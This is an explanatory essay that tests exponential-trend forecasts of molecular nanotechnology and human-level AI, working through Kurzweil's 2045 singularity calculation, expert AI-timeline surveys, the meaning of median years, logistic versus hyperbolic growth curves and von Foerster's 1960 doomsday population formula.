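# Can exponential trends date molecular nanotechnology to 2045 and human-level AI to 2050?

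## What do the two dates claim, and where do they come from?

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is a proposed form of manufacturing in which nanoscale machines would build complex products specified down to the atom. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters have given dates such as 2045 and 2050 for the arrival of these technologies, often by extrapolating trends. They take a quantity that has grown exponentially, such as the computing power a dollar buys, extend the curve, and read off the year in which it reaches a level that seems sufficient for the technology.

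In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil gave 2045 as the date of the "singularity", a wider upheaval that he expected after both molecular nanotechnology and human-level AI had arrived. The 2050 date comes mostly from surveys that asked AI experts for their judgment.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together so that they bond only at a chosen spot. Making bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis. Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules in bulk and lets them collide at random, and only some collisions give the wanted product. A mechanosynthetic machine would control the position and orientation of the molecules in every reaction, then join the small parts into larger ones, roughly as an assembly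 line does.

In the 1986 version, assemblers would also copy themselves. Technical proposals since Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) replace the self-replicating robots with something closer to a factory, perhaps weighing a kilogram or more, with molecular machinery inside. Whether such machinery could work well enough to be useful is still in dispute.

Most of what is now called nanotechnology consists of coatings, powders and other materials with nanometre-scale structure. Manufacturers produce these in bulk, without machines that place individual molecules, so growth in that industry is not by itself progress towards an assembler. A date for MNT also depends on which milestone counts as achieving it. The possible milestones range from the first bond that a machine makes in a chosen place to a table-top device that can make almost any product, and those two could be decades apart.

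### Human-level AI

"Nearly all the intellectual work people can do" doesn't specify how much counts as nearly all, which people set the standard, or whether the machine has to be affordable. Surveys differ on these points, and the choice of definition can change the estimated date by decades.

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that "most" was unclear, since it could mean most professions or the professions in which most people work. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept the term but changed the definition, partly because earlier respondents might have taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance. The new definition requires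 machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Earlier surveys produced median years from 2035 to 2050, while the 2016 respondents gave 2057 on the most similar question. It is hard to tell how much of the shift came from the stricter wording and how much from a change of opinion.

Comparing answers within one survey avoids that problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the year was 2116. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs, or close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They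 point out that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and that only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations persisted in the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the results as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

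Even with the definition fixed, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

Reports of these surveys also mix up their definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap between tasks and occupations but prints the older wording, "most human professions", beside the newer survey's numbers. This is an easy mistake to make because the two standards share a label, but it is serious because they are far apart. The forecasting site Metaculus uses yet another definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that most writers use for much the same thing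 as human-level AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

In a much smaller poll, the forecast date depended on the milestone. Müller and Bostrom cite a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference, who gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (be taken for human in conversation) by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. A reporter could have taken any of these years as the date of human-level AI.

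### The year 2045 and exponential growth

In the questions and answers that accompany his book, Kurzweil describes the singularity as the point when technical progress becomes so fast that unenhanced human intelligence cannot follow it. He sets it in 2045 because he projects that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expected the two technologies much earlier, with "nanotechnology-based manufacturing in the 2020s" using inexpensive table-top devices that rearrange matter at the molecular level. He expected the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of the same decade.

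Kurzweil gives 2045 as the date of the singularity, and he expected molecular nanotechnology about two decades sooner. A writer who cites him for molecular nanotechnology in 2045 has therefore mixed up the two dates. Kurzweil's book does put molecular nanotechnology and human-level AI on one timeline, but it doesn't date them to 2045 and 2050.

His argument rests on exponential growth, which means growth by a constant factor in each equal period. The doubling time is the period in which the quantity doubles. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

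x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

Kurzweil holds that information technologies double in power about once a year, by measures such as price-performance (the computation that a fixed sum buys). At one doubling a year, power grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, about a million in twenty and about a billion in thirty. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

Forecasters usually draw such growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as high as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of both sides shows why the curve then becomes a straight line:

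log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T.

The right-hand side is a constant plus t times 1/T, which is a line with slope 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line bends upwards if the doubling time shrinks and flattens if the doubling time lengthens.

On an ordinary scale, any short stretch of an exponential curve looks nearly straight. Kurzweil blames this for the "intuitive linear" view, the habit of projecting the current pace of change decades ahead when the pace is itself rising. He may well be right about the habit, but an exponential curve has no special point that marks a technology's arrival. To get a date, someone has to choose a threshold, a level of the measured quantity at which the technology is supposed to exist. For AI, Kurzweil could use the computing power of a human brain, but it is much less clear what one would measure for MNT.

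### The year 2050

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, assuming that science continues without major negative disruption. The median answers were as follows.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
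| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All replies | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 2050 that people quote as the view of leading AI scientists therefore rests on 29 replies. The figure for the whole sample is 2040, largely because participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to the goal of general AI, sent 72 of the 170 replies. Some retellings omit the 2050 figure. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, for example, shows 2040 for the most-cited authors, but all three of its years for that group match the combined figures, so someone appears to have copied the wrong numbers. An earlier poll of 35 conference participants, by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011,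 also had a median of 2050.

Müller and Bostrom did not ask their respondents to extrapolate a trend. Some may have done so privately, but the results show little sign of it. When asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 37% included faster computing hardware among their choices, fewer than the 48% who included cognitive science. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the years they gave. They write that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

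A later survey by Grace and colleagues did extrapolate from its answers. They asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they entered it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly, but far from the 93 years they gave for the automation of all occupations. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" model, which starts from a measured trend, also had a median near 2050.

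The most recent 2050 estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey of its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote instead gives the standard as "top human performance".) Respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The median conditional year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in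 forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a conditional year of 2047.

The 2013 and 2026 estimates both give 2050, but the match is close to a coincidence. The 2013 estimate is for AI that performs as well as a typical human in most professions, including physical ones. The 2026 estimate excludes physical work, sets a much higher standard for other work, and holds only if AGI comes this century.

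Some forecasts give much earlier years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of that in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. The 2027 and 2050 dates do not flatly contradict each other, because AI research is one occupation and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was dating all non-physical ones. But the gap is hard to explain by definitions alone, since Lifland and colleagues expect very rapid progress in AI to follow from such a system.

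### What a median year means

A forecaster's median year is the year by which, in that forecaster's view, the chance of arrival reaches 50%. People often misread it as the year in which the event will probably happen. Suppose someone thinks that, from 2027 on, a technology has a 4% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. The single most likely year is then 2027, because the chance of a *first* arrival falls a little every year after that. The same belief gives a median year of 2043, a probability of about 62% that the technology arrives by 2050, and an average year of 2051, which is later than the median because the small chance of a very late arrival pulls the average up.

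Real surveys have the same skew. In the poll by Müller and Bostrom, the median 50% year was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents chose years many centuries ahead and none could choose a year in the past.

A median year can also fail to exist. Let p be the probability that the technology ever arrives, and F(t) the probability that it arrives by year t *if* it ever does. Then

P(arrival by t) = p · F(t).

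F(t) rises towards 1, so the product rises towards p and never exceeds it. If p is below one half, the probability never reaches 50%, so there is no median year.

If one person held the median views of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with p = 0.8 for arrival before 2100, their probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their overall probability would reach 50% when F, the probability given arrival before 2100, reached 0.625. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is only a rough guide, because the medians of separate answers may not form a consistent set of views. A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, and so puts the 50% date about seven years too early.

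In some polls, many respondents answered "never." Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. If 12 more of the participants had said "never," that would have been the median answer. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, 4% of respondents chose "never" for the 50% mark and 16.5% chose it for the 90% mark. They left those answers out of the medians and means.

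Averages can also hide a split among respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Respondents asked for the probability that all occupations would be automatable within 50 years gave a median of 10%, so the typical respondent put the 50% year more than 50 years away. For 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster of researchers near zero and another near certainty, with the combined figure in between, where few individual answers fell. He recommends reporting two points on the curve rather than a single median year. Combining the answers on tasks and occupations, he gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

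A technology has an unconditional median arrival year only if its chance of ever arriving is at least one half. Most experts now put that chance well above one half for human-level AI, so the condition is mainly a technicality there, but MNT may not meet it. For example, someone might give MNT a 40% chance of ever working and think 2045 is the median year *if* it works. That person gives MNT a 20% chance of arriving by 2045 and has no unconditional median year for it.

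## How is a date calculated from an exponential trend?

To date a technology from an exponential trend, a forecaster needs the present level x₀, the doubling time T and a threshold L. Setting x₀ · 2^(t/T) equal to L and solving for t gives the wait, t = T · log₂(L/x₀). So

arrival year = present year + T · log₂(L/x₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and multiplying it by the doubling time T gives the number of years. Suppose $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ computations per second today, the threshold is 10¹⁶, and price-performance doubles every two years. Reaching the threshold requires a 100-fold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, so the date is a little over 13 years away.

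If the true threshold is k times higher than the forecaster thought, the date is later by T · log₂ k, where T is the doubling time. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the delay is about ten years if the quantity doubles every year and 20 if it doubles every two years. Overstating the present level by the same factor causes the same delay. The method is attractive because a thousandfold error, which would ruin most calculations, moves the date by only a decade or two in these cases.

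Kurzweil defends his date in *The Singularity Is Near* by arguing that if simulating a brain took 1,000 times more computation than he supposed, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and that a billionfold error would delay it by about 21 years. These delays are short because he assumes doubling times of under ten months. If the doubling time stayed at two years, the billionfold error would delay the singularity by 60 years.

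Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they are repeated in every doubling. Over 30 doublings, an extra three months on each adds seven and a half years, and an extra year on each adds 30. The doubling time is also the number the forecaster knows least about, since it has to describe future decades.

### Kurzweil's calculation of 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for 2045 from his book. The argument starts from a disputable estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ computations per second. Ten billion people would then have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ computations per second.

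Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. He expects the world to be spending about $10¹² a year on computation by then, which is a billion times $1,000. Multiplying 10¹⁷ by a billion gives 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity each year, equal to all living human brains. He does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it does not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. He projects that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, enough to match all living human brains. A year's production will then come to 10³⁵ computations per second, a billion times the human total, and he dates the singularity to that point.

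AI Impacts points out that this compares the capacity of all existing brains with only one year's output of computers. Correcting this mistake would barely change the date. If production doubles every year and no machine wears out, all existing machines together have about twice the capacity of the latest year's output, so counting them all would make the date about a year earlier.

### The acceleration behind the date

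The rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ matters far more. It is nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows roughly 13 years for it, which is about one doubling every five months. At the yearly doubling that Kurzweil cites for information technologies, 10¹⁷ in 2032 would become 10²⁶ in about 2062. With a constant doubling time of two years, it would take until about 2092. Kurzweil therefore has to assume that growth speeds up to get 2045.

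He says so openly, and the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a formula for it. The formula comes from data on twentieth-century calculators and computers. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 · (3.4)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The doubling time in this formula keeps shrinking. Working out the formula and its slope for several years gives the following.

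| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2032 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

According to the appendix, the formula predicts that $1,000 will buy the capacity of the human race "around the year 2049", not in 2045, when the curve is still about 40 times too low. The curve would not double every five months until the 2080s, after the relevant period. The growth between the two figures in the book's main text looks so extreme because the 2032 figure is about 150 times below the formula and the 2045 figure is about 40 times above it.

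The discrepancy may arise because the two figures count different things. The book adds that special-purpose chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet could raise the early-2030s figure from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁰. If the mid-2040s figure includes those gains, the comparison should start from 10²⁰. That leaves six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings in 13 years, and the doubling time of about eight months is close to what the formula gives. Even on this reading, a constant one-year doubling time would put the date at 2052, and a two-year doubling time at 2072.

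### Why a billion times?

Like the growth rate, the threshold is a choice. On Kurzweil's figures, machines match the combined capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, but his date is later because his threshold is a billion times that capacity. The table shows the date for other multiples, assuming parity in 2032 and constant spending of $10¹² a year.

| Yearly production compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5.2 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
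|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2042 | 2052 |
| A million times | 2041 | 2052 | 2072 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2062 | 2092 |
| A trillion times | 2049 | 2072 | 2112 |

AI Impacts finds it unclear why a disruptive event should happen only after a billionfold excess. It suggests that the number makes some sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. But that would make the date the latest one, and Kurzweil presents it as the expected one. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published for the book's twentieth anniversary, also notes that he never explains why the milestone is a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

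The essay also offers a more sympathetic reading, in which Kurzweil's singularity comes from what the extra computation makes possible, in particular human-level AI by 2029 and then, by 2045, a link between brains and computers with enough bandwidth for people to merge with AI. This reading ties the date to specific capabilities, but it also makes the billionfold figure a stand-in for engineering work that the formula does not measure. The formula does not measure progress in software either. Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone is not enough, but, as AI Impacts observes, he never expresses software progress in years in a way that would allow a comparison with hardware.

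Moving the threshold by a factor of a million changes the date by less than nine years at the accelerated pace in the table, but by 40 years with a two-year doubling time. Someone who accepts the acceleration can therefore ignore most of the dispute about the threshold.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) supports his extrapolation from recent data with an explanation of why growth should speed up. He argues that technology is an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to build the next. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on them, which pays for further improvement.

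Kurzweil accepts the usual objection that exponential trends run into limits, but only for a single technology, which he calls a "paradigm". Progress within a paradigm, such as the shrinking of transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off. He argues that when one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over. He counts five in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Because he already expected that paradigm to end, the fact that transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom does not refute his view.

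His evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale. He estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

A short mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is meant to explain the curve. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

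dW/dt = c₁c₂W,

which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N itself grows exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂N · W.

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N, so it rises in step with spending. The solution is a "double exponential", an exponential with another exponential in its exponent:

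W = W₀ · exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)).

So the acceleration comes entirely from the growth in resources. The model's weak point is its assumption that a dollar of effort stays equally productive however advanced the technology becomes. In the formula Kurzweil fitted to the data, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year. But he expects spending on computation to increase from about $10¹¹ in 2005 to $10¹² in 2030, or nearly 10% a year. If the model were right, the doubling time would shrink about tenfold over those 25 years, but in his fitted curve it shrinks by about a quarter. The curve may still describe the past well, but the model does not explain the curve.

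Research on semiconductors also appears to conflict with Kurzweil's equation. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critique of his ideas, cites work by economists at Stanford and MIT which found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it increased eighteenfold. In Kurzweil's equation, an eighteenfold rise in resources would make growth 18 times faster, but in practice it only maintained the existing growth rate. This comparison treats research spending as the resource in his model. He defines the resource more loosely, but it is hard to see which definition would make the equation fit the data.

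The chapter also criticizes Kurzweil's broader historical evidence, a chart on which milestones from the first cells to the computer come at ever shorter intervals. People remember and record recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list of milestones will tend to bunch up towards the present whatever the true pace of change. Kurzweil used lists from 15 different sources, but their compilers were all looking back from modern times. The objection seems right to me about the milestones, but it doesn't apply to the computing data, because machines have measurable speeds and prices.

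Scholars disagree about whether growth in those data has kept accelerating. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* covers computing from mechanical calculators to supercomputers and supports Kurzweil's claim of faster-than-exponential growth over the long run. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites another series that favours the claim, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's estimates of the world's total computing capacity. Capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that, so the doubling time fell from about 1.3 years to one year. But this growth partly reflects people buying more computers, so the series cannot show that computing capacity per dollar grew at an increasing rate.

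The economist William Nordhaus's *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* reports a different pattern, with one major break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, estimates that computer power grew by an average of close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002, doubling about every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's formula gives the same average for that period. A steady exponential and an accelerating one can therefore have the same average growth over six decades and still diverge afterwards, so the years since 2005 are a better test.

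### What $1,000 has bought since

Kurzweil gave several dates for when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one human brain. The chart in his book implies 2025, and the appendix implies 2023. In his questions and answers he says 2020, which he reaches in the book by counting special-purpose chips and borrowed idle computers.

*Halfway to the Singularity* puts the 2023 level two orders of magnitude lower. The figure comes from Kurzweil's own data in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which lists the machines with the best price-performance from 1939 to a Google AI chip of 2023.

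An independent series gives a similar result. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending and in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance in bit-operations, so one operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. In 8-bit operations, $1,000 bought about 7 × 10¹³ per second at the start and 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at the end. Kurzweil's formula gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ for the same dates. It therefore overestimates performance about 170-fold in early 2023 and about 570-fold at the end of 2025.

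The size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation, and it doubles with 16-bit operations. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow it by less than a factor of two. In other respects the comparison favours Kurzweil, because Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets and the price of the chip without the server. Companies also designed these chips for neural networks, and he expected such specialised hardware to run far ahead of ordinary computers.

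The growth rate is more informative than the gap. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's formula predicts a doubling every 11 months by then. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the longer-term growth rate is close to the average. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 of 2016. Yearly doubling over those nine years would have made it about 500 times more cost-effective.

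Other series show similar or slower growth. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom, in 2008, found a tenfold gain in instructions per second per dollar every 5.6 years, which is again a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.46 years for its whole dataset and 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) checked Kurzweil's trends and concluded that computations per dollar had so far kept growing exponentially. These findings support Kurzweil's expectation that growth would continue, but they give no sign of the shrinking doubling time that his date requires.

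With the measured values, the date formula gives about 2092. Reaching 10²⁶ from 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at the end of 2025 takes about 39 doublings of 1.7 years each. The ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval give 2081 and 2116. At 1.7 years per doubling, $1,000 would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2045, about 240 million times less than Kurzweil projected. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives a still lower range, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, as more likely for that year, though this would require growth to slow sharply from its recent pace.

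Higher spending could make up part of the difference, because Kurzweil's threshold is for total production, which depends on spending as well as price. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, each tenfold increase in spending beyond his $10¹² a year would bring the billionfold date forward by five to six years.

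## How far does the date move when the curve changes?

Multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed gives the right date only if the doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil's assumption that it shrinks made his date decades earlier, while a curve that levels off may never reach the required level. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and points out that such forecasts depend on choosing a suitable curve. Past data often fit several curves about equally well, even when those curves give very different dates.

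### Four growth curves

The main curves differ in what happens to the growth rate, the fraction by which a quantity x increases per year. If the growth rate r is constant, the doubling time is about 0.69/r years.

| Curve | Growth rate | Formula | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r, constant | x = x₀ · e^(rt) | Grows without limit, but is finite at every date |
| Logistic | r · (1 − x/M), falling as x nears M | x = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | Levels off at the ceiling M |
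| Double exponential | ab · e^(bt), rising with time | x = x₀ · exp(a(e^(bt) − 1)) | Keeps speeding up, but is finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | s · x^B, rising with x itself | x = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B) | Becomes infinite at the date t_c |

In the logistic formula, t₀ is the date when x reaches half its ceiling. The formula's S-shaped curve suits things that multiply while competing for a limited resource, such as bacteria in a dish.

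The double exponential and the hyperbola are superexponential, meaning their doubling times keep shrinking. Some forecasters fit such curves to the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, t_c. In the simplest case, with B = 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains before t_c. If 100 years remain, the next doubling takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

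### Why early data do not show a ceiling

Let E be the exponential curve that a logistic curve follows at the start. A little algebra on the logistic formula gives

x = E · (1 − x/M).

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, a gap that ordinary scatter in the data would hide. At half the ceiling it is 50% below, but by then growth has visibly slowed.

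Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 900.

| Curve | Value after 10 years | Value after 20 years | Reaches 900 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 32 | 1,024 | 19.6 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | 31.9 | 929 | 19.9 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 31.0 | 506 | 26.3 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 800 | 30.8 | 449 | never |

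After ten years the four values lie within 4% of one another. If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, nobody could tell the curves apart, although one of them never reaches the threshold.

For a threshold L and an initial doubling time T, the ceiling delays the date by

T · log₂(1 / (1 − L/M)).

The delay is one doubling time if the threshold is half the ceiling, and 3.3 doubling times if it is 90% of the ceiling. If the threshold is at or above the ceiling, the curve never reaches it, so there is no date. A forecaster can ignore the problem if the threshold is far below any plausible ceiling, but a forecaster who doesn't know where the ceiling is can't tell whether the threshold is far enough below it.

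Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty by simulation in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They generated artificial data from S-curves, added errors, and fitted logistic curves to the results about 35,000 times. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.)

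This rule is little help with a technology that is still growing exponentially, because the rule requires data up to about the point where growth slows. Even a 20% error in the estimated ceiling can matter a great deal. Suppose the threshold is 90% of the estimated ceiling. If the true ceiling is 20% higher, the delay is two doubling times, and if it is 20% lower, the quantity never reaches the threshold.

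Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error and that he had been unlucky. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but an S-curve is still not a safe, cautious alternative to an exponential, because someone who fits one too early will tend to predict the end of growth too soon.

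### The population formula that becomes infinite in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them. If t is the year, their formula for the population is

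N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The formula's denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, giving an infinite population. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The curve was serious work, and it fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7%.

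Its inventors also had a reason for choosing a hyperbola. Exponential growth needs no interaction between people. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, so does their total. But people communicate, copy one another's inventions and cooperate against natural hazards. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger population would do these things better, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people.

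They put the uncertainty of the date at 5.5 years either way. To show that the estimate was reliable, they argued that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimates seemed to be converging on the correct date.

The actual population has not followed the curve. The next table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates and shows the growth rate the formula requires in each year.

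| Year | Formula | United Nations estimate | Growth rate required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% |

For more than three decades the formula seemed to underestimate the world's population. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The real population fell behind the curve soon afterwards.

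The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and then declined, while the formula implied that it would keep rising. By 2000 it was about 1.3%, roughly a third of the rate the formula implied. This didn't show in the total for decades because rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, and slower growth took a long time to erase that lead. Checking the growth rate as well as the level can therefore reveal earlier that an accelerating trend has broken.

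The cause was a fall in fertility. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. The economist Oded Galor favours the explanation that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, but they expected this to require some deliberate system of control.

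The good fit did not indicate that the curve would change, because the data came almost entirely from centuries in which a more productive society supported more surviving children, and included no example of that link breaking. The stated error of 5.5 years did not indicate it either, because it measured only the scatter around a hyperbola, assuming the hyperbola would continue to hold.

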